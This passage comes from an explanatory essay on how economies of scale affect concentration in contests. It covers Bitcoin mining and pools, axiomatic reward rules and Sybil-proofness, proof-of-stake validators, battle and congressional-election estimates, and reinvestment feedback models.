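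They also point out that the miners with the lowest power prices tend to be the largest, and conclude that using an average price makes the estimate too high. But a simple average seems to make it too low, because it gives too little weight to the low prices that large miners pay. Suppose a large miner buys 900 kilowatt-hours at 4 cents each and a small one buys 100 at 8 cents, for a total of $44. Dividing $44 by the simple average price of 6 cents gives 733 kilowatt-hours, although the miners used 1,000. This underestimate offsets some or all of the error from ignoring profit.

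### What concentration puts at risk

The most serious danger is that one miner, or a group acting together, controls more than half of the hash rate. Bitcoin's rules treat the longest chain of blocks as the valid record. A majority miner can ignore everyone else's blocks and build its own chain, which will eventually become the longest. Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that such a miner ends up with all the blocks in every equilibrium. The miner could also make a payment, receive the goods and then replace the part of the record that contains the payment.

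Buying enough machines to match the network's 915 exahashes per second would cost an outside attacker about $23.5 billion. This assumes the price of $25.70 per terahash per second that Kılıç and Akar quote for one machine. Existing owners who together had more than half of the network's computing power would not need to buy anything. Concentrated ownership makes it easier for them to coordinate, since fewer have to agree. But they would have a strong reason not to attack, because a collapse in confidence would reduce the value of their bitcoin and their machines.

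Censorship depends more on pools, because the operator usually decides which transactions go into a block. If pools with 75% of the hash rate refused to include a payment, the remaining miners would still include it, but the average wait for a block from a willing miner would rise from ten minutes to 40. A majority could stop the payment completely by also refusing to build on any block that contained it. Members of a pool can limit this power by leaving. Newer software such as Stratum V2 is meant to let them choose the transactions themselves, although Arnosti and Weinberg point out that it would not make miners' costs more equal.

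A dominant manufacturer poses another risk. In 2017, researchers found a backdoor that would have let Bitmain shut down any of its Antminer machines. If three quarters of the network had stopped at once, blocks would have come about every 40 minutes until the difficulty adjusted. An attacker would have needed only an eighth of the original hash rate to control half of what remained.

Concentration could also affect what users pay. Levy, Weinberg and Zhou (2025), in *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users*, model a contest in two stages. Miners first compete for space in the record, with rewards proportional to what they spend. They then sell that space to users who want to record transactions. A miner that leaves some of its space empty can push up the price, but it gains only on the space it still sells. A small miner therefore has little reason to leave space empty,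 while a large one might.

Levy and colleagues find that the largest miner's share determines whether there is an equilibrium in which miners sell all their space. The HHI can be misleading. Five equal miners have an HHI of 0.20 and a largest share of 20%. One miner with 40% and sixty with 1% each have an HHI of 0.17, but the largest miner is in a much better position to raise prices.

This protection covers only patient users, who do not mind which block includes their transaction. If a user needs a transaction in the next block, the miner who produces that block can charge a monopoly price, even if its share of the network is tiny. Levy and colleagues also find that the reward paid in new bitcoin does not affect users' prices in a pure equilibrium, although a larger reward can make such an equilibrium possible.

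So far, the sums at stake for users are small. Fees averaged about $1,500 per block in mid-2026, or roughly $80 million a year, compared with $12 billion in total mining revenue. As the supply of new bitcoin keeps halving, miners will depend more on fees, and the largest miner's power over prices could matter more.

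## Can a reward rule remove the advantage of size?

A designer can encourage small participants by setting the exponent below one, so that they earn more per unit than large ones, but this works only if a large participant cannot pose anonymously as many small ones. With an exponent above one, participants gain by merging. Only proportional rewards give participants no reason to split or merge, and even then large participants keep any advantage they have in costs.

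### Splitting and merging

Suppose four participants each invest one unit. At α = 2, if two of them merge, they have a score of 4, against 1 for each of the others, and their joint share rises from 50% to 67%. At α = 0.5, a participant that splits its unit between two identities scores 0.71 with each, or 1.41 in total, and its share rises from 25% to 32%.

| Exponent α | Joint share of two who merge (50% at α = 1) | Share of one who splits in two (25% at α = 1) |
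|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.1 | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 67% | 14% |

These gains come out of the other participants' shares. At α = 2, if the other two also merged, each pair would be back to 50%. At α = 0.5, one participant with 100 identities would get 77% of the prize, but if all four had 100, each would be back to 25%.

When splitting is free, all participants split their investment into identities as small as the rules permit. All identities then have the same score, so a participant's share depends only on how many it has. That number is proportional to its investment, so the exponent is in effect one again.

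### Why only proportional rewards pass both tests

The axioms behind the share formula allow any positive exponent. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, use a different set, which allows only one rule. In their model, a rule takes a list of miners' hash rates, in whole units, and gives each miner an expected reward of zero or more. The total reward available is 1. They require:

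- Symmetry: if miners exchange hash rates, they exchange expected rewards in the same way.
- Strong budget balance: the expected rewards always add up to 1.
- Sybil-proofness: if a miner splits into several identities ("sybils") with no more hash rate in total, their combined expected reward is no higher than the miner's was.
- Weak collusion-proofness: if a group merges into one miner with no more hash rate in total, and divides the reward in proportion to members' hash rates, at least one member gets no more than before.

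Chen and colleagues prove that the proportional rule is the only one that satisfies all four. The proof starts with n miners who have one unit each. By symmetry and budget balance, each gets 1/n. Suppose that Ann has three units, and Bob and Carol have one each. If Ann split into three identities, there would be five equal miners, and her three would get 3/5 in total. If she got less than 3/5 as a single miner, she would gain by splitting. If she got more, three separate miners with one unit each would gain by merging. She must therefore get 3/5, which leaves 1/5 each for Bob and Carol.

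The same argument then applies to lists with two miners larger than one unit, then three, and so on, because at each stage, splitting one of the large miners produces a list already covered at the previous stage.

In *Bitcoin: An Axiomatic Approach and an Impossibility Theorem* (2020), Leshno and Strack reach the same conclusion from three requirements: miners are anonymous, have no incentive to consolidate, and have no incentive to use fake identities. Arnosti and Weinberg cite both results to justify assuming proportional rewards in their 2022 model.

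Bitcoin could use a different reward rule. Chen and colleagues describe a protocol that collects many solutions to an easier puzzle, estimates each miner's hash rate from them and then applies almost any reward rule. With 10,000 of these solutions per block, a miner with 1% of the hash rate would find about 100, so the estimate would typically be within about 10% of the true value. The obstacle is how miners would respond to the rule.

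Allowing the protocol to withhold part of the reward does not help small miners either. Chen and colleagues find that, under a slightly stronger axiom against merging, the only rules left multiply every miner's proportional reward by the same fraction. That fraction can depend on the total hash rate, but large and small miners still earn the same reward per unit of hash rate.

The axioms take hash rates as given, so they do not cover mergers that reduce competition. In a proportional contest with four identical participants, each makes a profit of 6.25% of the prize. If three merge and everyone then adjusts their investment, the two remaining participants each make 25%, so the three who merged raise their joint profit from 18.75% to 25%. A merger of only two would lower their joint profit from 12.5% to 11.1%, because the others would take a larger share. With ten participants, at least eight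 would have to merge to raise their joint profit.

### Why miners still form pools

Bitcoin's rewards are proportional, yet most miners join pools. The usual explanation is that they are risk-averse. Suppose two miners each have a 10% chance of winning a reward of 1, and each values an amount of money at its square root. Mining alone is worth 0.10 to each. If they pool and split the reward, each has a 20% chance of winning half, which is worth 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.14.

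Chen and colleagues prove that if miners are risk-averse, a rule that gives each reward to a single winner can satisfy the axioms only if it never pays anyone. Leshno and Strack likewise find that any protocol meeting their other requirements gives risk-averse miners a strict incentive to merge.

Dividing every reward among the miners solves this problem, because a miner with 1% of the hash rate then receives about 1% of each block's reward without joining a pool. *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (2025) proposes a way to do this for Bitcoin and similar currencies, in which blocks record miners' partial solutions and the protocol divides the reward according to them. The design is also meant to make strategies such as withholding blocks unprofitable, but its advantage over simpler rules disappears as an attacker approaches half of the hash rate.

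Other protocols could reduce the number of blocks that small miners lose in collisions. Arnosti and Weinberg recommended designs such as GHOST, which is meant to discard fewer blocks, and Algorand, which discards none. The benefit would be small for Bitcoin, since collisions add less than 0.001 to the exponent by the earlier estimate. It would be greater for a currency that produces blocks every few seconds, because collisions would be more frequent.

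### Proportional rewards do not equalise costs

All these remedies make rewards closer to proportional to output, but the effective exponent, α'/β, also depends on costs. With proportional rewards (α' = 1) and β = 0.91, the exponent is still 1.1.

Setting α' to 0.91 as well would cancel the economies of scale only if miners could not register their machines under several names. A miner with ten times the output of another has about 8.1 times the cost, and would now have 8.1 times the score, so size would bring no advantage. But if the miner kept all its machines in one building and registered them under ten names, its score would be ten times as high for the same 8.1 times the cost, which is 23% more per dollar.

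### Proof of stake

A more radical remedy is to change what participants invest. In a proof-of-stake system, participants called validators lock up, or stake, some of the currency itself, and their chance of adding a block is proportional to their stake. Arnosti and Weinberg suggested in 2018 that this might reduce differences in cost, because the price of a currency varies much less between buyers than the price of electricity does.

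Validators still have fixed costs. Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026), in *Does Delegation Deliver?*, studied Solana, a large blockchain where owners of its currency, SOL, can delegate their stake to a validator for a share of the rewards. Every validator pays about the same for voting on blocks and for hardware, but revenue rises with stake. Between December 2024 and March 2026, costs were 2.4 to 2.8 SOL per two-day period, while the median validator earned only 2 to 3 SOL at the start.

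Up to 45% of validators were losing money at any one time, and the number of active validators fell from 1,397 to 775. Most of those that left were unprofitable at the time, and many had previously received a subsidy. Throughout the period, about 20 validators held a third of the stake, enough to block the network's decisions. Sokoto and colleagues note that some departures may have been efficient, because the price of SOL fell by about 60%.

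Fixed costs explain the exit of small validators better than the size of the largest ones. Average revenue was never below 37 SOL per period, at least 13 times the cost of running a validator. If validators had shared revenue equally, all of them would have been profitable. Delegation matters more for the largest validators, since 10 to 17 accounts controlled a third of all stake and could decide which validators received it. Some of these accounts belong to exchanges and other intermediaries that pool many owners' money.

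Validators can also differ in what it costs them to hold the currency. *The Financialization of Proof-of-Stake* (Perepelitsa, 2026) models investors who stake to balance riskier investments elsewhere, and ordinary users who need unstaked currency for transactions. As the investors' wealth grows, they stake more, which drives the return on staking towards zero, and the users stop staking. Perepelitsa notes that earlier models without outside investments did not find concentration inevitable.

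This result requires the variance of the outside returns to exceed their average. A stock index that returns 7% a year with a standard deviation of 16% does not meet this condition, since its variance is 2.6%. An investment with a standard deviation of 60% has a variance of 36% and probably meets it. The model predicts which group will own the stake, but that group could still have many members.

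Some proof-of-stake systems limit the rewards of size. *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (2018) proposes rewards that rise with a pool's stake up to a cap and then stay constant, which gives large pools a reason to break up. An operator could respond by running several pools. *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024) explains that the scheme therefore pays a bonus for stake that operators own themselves, which makes it harder for someone with little stake to run most of the pools. A wealthy operator could still afford to run several. The blockchain Cardano has used the scheme since July 2020.

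Sokoto and colleagues recommend that each extra unit of stake earn a validator less once its stake exceeds the median. A large validator on Solana could avoid this by splitting its stake between two validators, for an extra cost of about 2.8 SOL per period. Sui, another blockchain, caps each validator's voting power at 10%. A cap limits the largest share, which Levy and colleagues found to be the measure that matters for users' prices, but it applies to validators rather than owners.

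Splitting can be profitable even without a cap. *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) shows that when pools divide their rewards in proportion to stake, a large holder may gain by joining several pools under different names.

### What verified identities would allow

An exponent below one removes the advantage of size only if running two identities costs one person more than it would cost two people. *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (2019) calls this difference the Sybil cost and finds that it is zero in every blockchain known to its authors that anyone can join. A trusted organisation could impose a Sybil cost by checking who people are, but the system would then depend on that organisation.

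Charging the same fee for every identity is not a substitute. At α = 0.5, the cheapest way to buy score is to create multiple identities and invest an amount equal to the fee in each. With a fee of $1,000, someone with $200,000 would create 100 identities and someone with $20,000 would create ten. Rewards would again be proportional to spending, except for people with less than $2,000, who would get less per dollar.

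If reliable checks prevented participants from registering machines under extra names, a designer could choose the exponent freely. An α' of 0.91 would then cancel the economies of scale in the earlier example. Much lower exponents would make a mining network cheaper to attack, because halving the exponent halves total spending if shares stay the same, and lower spending means less computing power.

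People could also rent out their identities. Suppose that α = 0.5, a thousand participants invest one unit each, and one participant invests 100. The large participant gets 1.0% of the prize under one name, but would get 9.1% if it split its investment equally between its own name and 99 rented ones. It could pay up to 0.08% of the prize for each rented name, which is nearly as much as a small participant receives. Someone who did not plan to take part would have good reason to accept such an offer.

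Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) ask in *Scarcity Is Not Enough* which resources make it expensive to imitate many participants for a long time. They define C(s, T) as the least new spending needed to have the influence of s participants for T periods. Mining hardware and stake can be divided, transferred and reused, so a single purchase can provide that influence for all T periods. If one participant's influence costs one unit, the influence of 100 participants for 1,000 periods costs 100 units plus the cost of coordination. If a person or device must instead participate anew in every period, and that participation is not transferable, the cost is at least 100,000 units.

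Maleki and colleagues conclude that no change to a protocol's rules can make this cost grow in proportion to both s and T as long as the resource is divisible, transferable and reusable and influence adds up across identities. But in their example of reusable hardware or stake, the purchase cost is proportional to s, so large participants get no discount. The two kinds of resource differ in how the cost grows over time. Their measure also counts only new spending, so it omits the other returns that someone who stakes currency gives up in every period.

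The theorem does not rule out exponents below one, because it assumes that influence adds up across identities. Maleki and colleagues point out that square-root rules break this assumption. They also acknowledge that rented devices, markets in credentials and automation could weaken systems that rely on one person or device per identity.

### Contests with known participants

In an election with registered candidates or a research competition between universities, the organiser knows who is taking part and can use other methods. Ann and Bob again have unit costs of 0.5 and 1, and the exponent is 1.5. The table compares the ordinary contest with two alternatives. In one, neither may invest more than 0.3 units. In the other, the organiser multiplies Ann's score by 0.35, which exactly offsets her lower cost.

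| | Ann's expected share | Total spending | Ann's profit | Bob's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74% | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Cap of 0.3 units each | 50% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Handicap on Ann | 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Both methods equalise the shares. The cap reduces spending, so it suits contests where spending is wasteful, such as lobbying. The handicap increases spending because Ann and Bob now compete as equals.

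The cap has to apply to what participants buy. If the organiser instead limited each participant's spending to 20% of the prize, Ann could still buy twice as much as Bob and would still get 74%. Caps can also allow many more participants to be active. At α = 1.1, at most eleven can be active without a cap, but 111 identical participants can be active if each may spend no more than 0.9% of the prize. Together they would still spend almost the whole prize.

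A handicap requires the organiser to know how participants' costs differ. It can also discourage efficiency. If the organiser adjusts the handicap whenever Ann's cost changes, Ann's profit stays at 12.5% of the prize, so she has no reason to reduce her cost. A handicap does not change the exponent either. With an exponent of 1.5, at most three participants can be active in a pure equilibrium, however carefully the organiser offsets their costs.

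Dividing the prize can raise the limit on the number of active participants. Suppose α = 1.5 and the organiser awards two equal prizes, one after the other, based on the same investments, and the winner of the first cannot win the second. Four identical participants can then be active. Each has a 50% chance of winning one of the prizes, spends 21.9% of the total prize money and makes an expected profit of 3.1% of that total.

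The rule against winning twice is essential because, without it, the same three participants could be the active ones in two separate contests, each for half the money. Caps and limits on winning also give companies a new reason to split, since a company that has reached its limit could enter a subsidiary. The organiser therefore has to know who controls each entrant as well as its name.

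## Which other competitions have increasing returns?

The few estimates of the exponent α outside mining vary widely. It appears to be below one for seventeenth-century battles and above two for battles in the Second World War, while no single value fits spending in US congressional elections. All these estimates are uncertain, partly because participants adjust their investments to their chances of winning. A participant can also come to dominate over time by reinvesting its winnings, and the exponent then has different effects than in a single contest.

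Economists have also applied the share formula to advertising, patent races, lawsuits and sport, but Jia and colleagues noted in 2013 that only a small body of research had estimated it from data. Battles and elections are among the easier contests to estimate it for, because records often show what both sides invested and who won.

### Battles

In a battle, each side's investment is the force it brings, and its share is its chance of winning. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester argued that a larger army's advantage can be more than proportional to its size. He modelled a battle in which every soldier can fire at any enemy, so each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the other's numbers. If 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally good ones to the end, the larger army loses only about 270, because its advantage in firepower keeps growing. An army's strength in this model is proportional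 to the square of its size, so an army half as large needs soldiers four times as effective to match it. If soldiers cannot concentrate their fire, as in guerrilla warfare, the larger army loses 1,000, and strength is proportional to size.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated the exponent from 315 European battles of the seventeenth century and 188 observations from the Second World War, allowing for differences between armies. The estimate is 0.70 for the seventeenth century (95% confidence interval about 0.47 to 0.94) and 3.42 for the Second World War (about 2.1 to 4.7). The table shows what these exponents imply for two sides that differ only in the force they bring.

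| Larger force relative to smaller | Chance that the larger wins, α = 0.70 | Chance that the larger wins, α = 3.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52% | 58% |
| 1.5 times | 57% | 80% |
| 2 times | 62% | 91% |
| 3 times | 68% | 98% |

The data for the two periods measure force differently, so the fivefold increase in the estimated exponent does not show that returns to size rose fivefold. The seventeenth-century figures count soldiers. The later ones compare "combat power", a rating developed by the retired colonel Trevor Dupuy that also accounts for factors such as weapons and terrain. If such a rating partly reflects how well each army fought in the battle itself, it will predict the winner too well, and the estimated exponent will be too high.

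Both exponents also leave out the cost of the force. By the earlier conversion, rising unit costs could cancel the increasing returns, but only if they rose very steeply. At an exponent of 3.42, doubling combat power would have to multiply the total cost by almost eleven for returns to be constant overall.

Counting the armies in a battle does not test the cap on active participants, because a battle normally has two sides whatever the exponent. For exponents above 2, the theory also predicts that evenly matched sides will vary their forces unpredictably and that a much weaker side will often stay out. A list of battles omits those that a weaker side avoided, so it cannot show how often weaker sides stayed out.

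The share formula might also be wrong for battles. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer considered the alternative that success depends on the difference between two sides' resources instead of their ratio. Hwang gives the example of two soldiers fighting one, who have the same chance of winning as 2,000 against 1,000 under the ratio rule, but the same chance as 1,001 against 1,000 under the difference rule. Hirshleifer thought the ratio rule suited an open battlefield with full information, and the difference rule suited conflicts where the loser can retreat to a refuge or the winner tires.

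Hwang tested the two rules on the seventeenth-century battles using a more general formula that includes both. One of its parameters is 0 under the difference rule and approaches 1 under the ratio rule. Hwang estimated this parameter at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which fits the ratio rule and is far from the difference rule. Peeters (2010), in *The shape of success*, also found that the ratio rule fits better in the four major American sports leagues. These results support the general form of the share formula but are compatible with exponents above or below one.

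### Congressional elections

*Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Contests with Uncertainty* (Shakhgildyan, 2023) studies 6,562 US House races between 1972 and 2016 in which an incumbent faced a challenger. Campaign spending is the investment, and the chance of winning the seat is the share. Incumbents spent an average of $1.06 million, compared with $400,000 for challengers (in 2016 dollars), and won 94% of the races.

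Shakhgildyan estimates the incumbent's chance of winning at each ratio of spending, without assuming a particular exponent. These chances can be converted into exponents. If the share formula holds and incumbency multiplies a candidate's score by a constant, doubling the incumbent's spending relative to the challenger's multiplies the incumbent's odds of winning by 2^α.

| Incumbent's spending relative to challenger's | Incumbent's chance of winning | Implied exponent |
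|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 times | From 85% to 88% | 0.4 |
| From 2 to 4 times | From 88% to 94% | 1.1 |
| From 3 to 6 times | From 91% to 98% | 2.3 |

The exponent averages about 0.73 over the range from equal spending to four times as much. The last figure in the table is especially imprecise, because rounding in the published chances alone means it could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.8.

Weak challengers may explain this apparent pattern of increasing returns. A challenger who is outspent six to one is often a weak candidate who could not attract donors and would have lost anyway. Shakhgildyan's method assumes that everything else affecting the result, such as reputation, is independent of spending. If weak challengers raise less money, the method attributes some of the effect of their weakness to the spending gap.

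Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that money explains only a small part of incumbents' success. An incumbent who spends the same as the challenger still wins 85% of the time, so unequal spending adds only about nine percentage points to incumbents' win rate, though it added nearly 15 between 2002 and 2016. Shakhgildyan also finds that incumbents can raise money at lower cost. Name recognition and cheaper fundraising help a candidate win at any exponent, so the dominance of incumbents is not evidence of increasing returns.

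House races usually have two serious candidates, and the voting system is a simpler explanation for this than increasing returns. Only the candidate with the most votes wins, so voters have reason to abandon a third candidate who is unlikely to come first. An exponent of 2 would also allow only two serious candidates, but an exponent of 0.73 sets no limit on the number.

### Why exponents are hard to estimate

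In elections, money affects the candidates' chances, but their chances also affect how much money they raise and spend. Suppose the true exponent is one, so an incumbent's odds of winning equal a popularity factor multiplied by the ratio of the incumbent's spending to the challenger's. If donors prefer likely winners, a popular incumbent with a factor of 9 might outspend the challenger three to one, which gives odds of 27 to 1. A less popular incumbent with a factor of 3 might only match the challenger's spending, which gives odds of 3 to 1. A researcher who cannot observe popularity will see that the odds are nine times higher when the spending ratio is three times higher, and will conclude that the exponent is two.

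The error can also make the exponent look too low. If incumbents spend heavily only when they are in trouble, a safe incumbent with a factor of 27 might match the challenger's spending and have odds of 27 to 1. A threatened incumbent with a factor of 3 might spend three times as much as the challenger and have odds of 9 to 1. Spending would then appear to reduce the chance of winning, even though the exponent is still one.

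This problem seems to have misled some early research on congressional elections, which found that challengers' spending mattered more than incumbents'. *The Spending Game*, which models how candidates respond to an expected close race, finds that incumbents' spending has at least as large an effect. Spending by one side may also lead the other to spend more, as Kenkel and Meisels (2023) point out in a working draft, *Competition and Free-Riding in Electoral Campaigns with Outside Spending*. Their model, fitted to House races from 2004 to 2020, cannot detect increasing returns because it assumes that a candidate's score is one plus the effective amount spent. A 1% increase in spending then always raises the score by less than 1%.

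One remedy is to find something that changes investment but has no other effect on the result. Jia and colleagues give the example of rainfall, which researchers have used to study civil conflict. Another remedy is to exclude the contests where feedback is most likely. In a study of professional basketball, Jia dropped games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, since coaches often rest their best players once a game is decided. Jia also dropped games after 31 March, when some teams already know their final standing and may stop trying.

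Investment is also hard to measure. Jia and colleagues note that morale, intelligence and logistics help to win battles but are difficult to add to a count of soldiers. Random errors in the recorded forces make the estimated exponent too low, because some of the recorded differences between armies are not real. If such errors accounted for a third of the variation in the logarithm of the recorded force ratios, a true exponent of 1.05 would be estimated as about 0.70. The seventeenth-century estimate therefore does not rule out mildly increasing returns.

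Data on contests usually leave out those who chose not to compete. An outnumbered commander may fight only when he has a hidden advantage, such as better ground, and a small firm may stay in a market only because its costs are unusually low. The small competitors in the data therefore do better than those that stayed out would have, so the estimated exponent is again too low. The effect is likely to be strongest when returns are increasing, because more small competitors stay out.

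Even with good data, several formulas may fit the results equally well. The share formula assumes that luck follows a particular distribution, and a normal distribution gives very similar predictions. Jia and colleagues cite a survey's conclusion that telling the two apart would take an unrealistic amount of data. Estimates are most reliable over the range of investments that the data cover. For example, a formula fitted to battles between armies of similar size is weak evidence of what happens when one army is ten times as large as the other.

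### When winners reinvest

In European football, revenue from a successful season helps a club pay for better players in the next. Peeters and Szymanski (2014), in *Financial fair play in European football*, examined break-even rules, which limit how much of their own money owners can put into a club. They found that the rules could substantially reduce payrolls but strengthen the traditional top teams. When clubs can spend only what they earn, past success has more influence on future success.

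A simple model isolates this effect. Participants start with some units of wealth, and new units arrive one at a time. The probability that a participant receives each new unit is proportional to that participant's current holdings raised to a power γ, the feedback exponent. All winnings are automatically reinvested, so participants don't choose how much to invest. Suppose that Ann has 80% of the units and Bob has 20%.

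| Feedback exponent γ | Ann's chance of winning the next unit | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | Equal shares |
| 1 | 80% | A random split that lasts |
| 1.1 | 82% | One participant has nearly everything |
| 2 | 94% | One participant has nearly everything |

When γ is below one, Ann's chance of winning the next unit is less than her share of existing units, so her share tends to fall towards half. When γ is one, her chance equals her share, so on average her share stays the same. When γ is above one, her share tends to rise. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher analysed this change at γ = 1 in their 2002 paper *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, and Chung, Handjani and Jungreis gave new proofs for all three cases in *Generalizations of Polya's Urn Problem* in 2003.

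The result for γ above one is the most surprising, because it holds even if the participants start equal. One proof gives each participant a clock that rings whenever the participant gains a unit. A participant with k units waits a random time for its next one, with an average of 1/k^γ. If these times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a participant's clock rings first is proportional to k^γ, as in the model.

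For a participant who starts with one unit, the average time needed to gain infinitely many is 1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ and so on. At γ = 2 this sum is about 1.64, so each participant would gain infinitely many units in a finite time. One of them gets there first, while the others still have a finite number, so from some point on that participant wins every new unit. At γ = 1 the sum is infinite, so nobody gains infinitely many units in a finite time, and everyone keeps gaining units.

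When γ is exactly one, early luck has permanent effects. If Ann and Bob start with one unit each, every long-run split between them is equally likely. If they start with 50 units each, one new unit matters much less, and the standard deviation of Ann's long-run share is 5 percentage points. Ten participants who start with one unit each have an HHI of 0.10 at first and 0.18 on average in the long run, although none started with an advantage. If they start with 100 units each, the long-run average is 0.101.

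### How long dominance takes

When the feedback exponent is only slightly above one, a participant becomes dominant only after the total number of units has grown enormously. The next table shows how many times larger the total must become for a participant's share to rise from 60% to 90% against a single rival. The calculation leaves out luck, which is reasonable if both start with many units.

| Feedback exponent γ | Growth in total units |
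|---|---|
| 1.1 | 36 million times |
| 1.25 | 1,500 times |
| 1.5 | 53 times |
| 2 | 11 times |

An industry with a feedback exponent of 1.1 would therefore be unlikely to become a near-monopoly this way, since no market grows 36 million times larger without major changes in technology or competition. At an exponent of 2, the same change would take about 25 years if total holdings grew by 10% a year.

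The same exponent has very different effects in a single contest where participants choose their investments. The comparison below assumes many identical participants and, for the single contest, a pure equilibrium.

| Exponent | Single contest | Reinvestment in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Everyone has an equal share | Everyone has an equal share |
| 1 | Everyone has an equal share | A random split |
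| 1.1 | 5 to 11 have equal shares | One has nearly everything |
| 2 | 2 have equal shares | One has nearly everything |

In a single contest, participants stop adding units when the extra reward, after dilution, no longer covers the cost. The reinvestment model has no such limit, because participants put all their winnings back in even when this is unprofitable. Real firms can pay out their profits instead, and a firm that has fallen behind can borrow to catch up. The model is therefore most relevant where reinvestment is automatic or outside money is scarce.

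Newcomers can also limit dominance. In a version of the model studied by Chung and colleagues, each new unit has a fixed chance of going to a new participant instead of an existing one. If that chance is 10% and γ is above one, a single participant still ends up with about 90% of all units, because it wins nearly every unit that doesn't go to a newcomer. If the chance is 10% and γ is one, there are many small participants and a few very large ones, but an existing participant's expected share falls by about half each time the total number of units grows a thousandfold.

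### Compounding stakes in cryptocurrencies

Proof-of-stake currencies come close to the case where γ is one, because a validator that adds its rewards to its stake raises its chance of winning the next block in the same proportion. On average, every validator's stake grows by the same percentage, so although the rich do get richer in coins, as critics worry, small validators do too.

Roşu and Saleh prove in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* (2021) that when investors cannot trade, each investor's expected future share of the coins equals their current share, and shares stabilize in the long run. The result also holds when risk-neutral investors can trade, because they gain nothing on average by accumulating coins to win more rewards.

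How far shares drift before they settle depends on the size of the reward relative to the initial supply of coins. The table applies the formula for γ = 1 to a validator who starts with 10% of the stake. It assumes that each block pays the same reward and that everyone stakes all their coins.

| Initial supply divided by reward per block | Standard deviation of the validator's final share |
|---|---|
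| 100 | 3.0 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 percentage points |

Luck has little effect on validators' relative wealth when a currency's initial supply is a million times the reward. But if the currency starts with few coins and pays large rewards, chance can make some early validators much richer than others. Fanti and colleagues identify the same danger in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* and ask which reward schedule would reduce it most.

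They propose a reward that grows with the total stake, so that every block adds the same percentage to it. With constant rewards, early blocks add a larger percentage than later ones, so their winners gain a bigger advantage in every later block. For example, suppose the total stake grows from 100 coins to 1,000 over 900 blocks, and a validator starts with 10% of it. The validator's final share has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points with constant rewards and 2.3 points with rewards that grow in proportion to the stake. The improvement is larger when the stake grows more. If the stake grew a hundredfold over many blocks, the standard deviation would be less than half what it is with constant rewards.

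These results assume that validators of every size earn the same average return. Fixed running costs, such as those on Solana, break this assumption. Suppose one validator has ten times the stake of another and earns 6% a year after costs, while the smaller one earns 5%. If both reinvest everything, the larger will have 16 times the smaller one's stake after 50 years. Luck alone does not tend to favour the larger validator, but differences in return can steadily concentrate ownership.

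People who hold the currency but do not stake it also end up with a smaller share of the supply. If rewards increase the supply by 5% a year, someone who leaves their coins unstaked for 20 years keeps 38% of their original share. The rest goes to those who stake, large and small holders alike.
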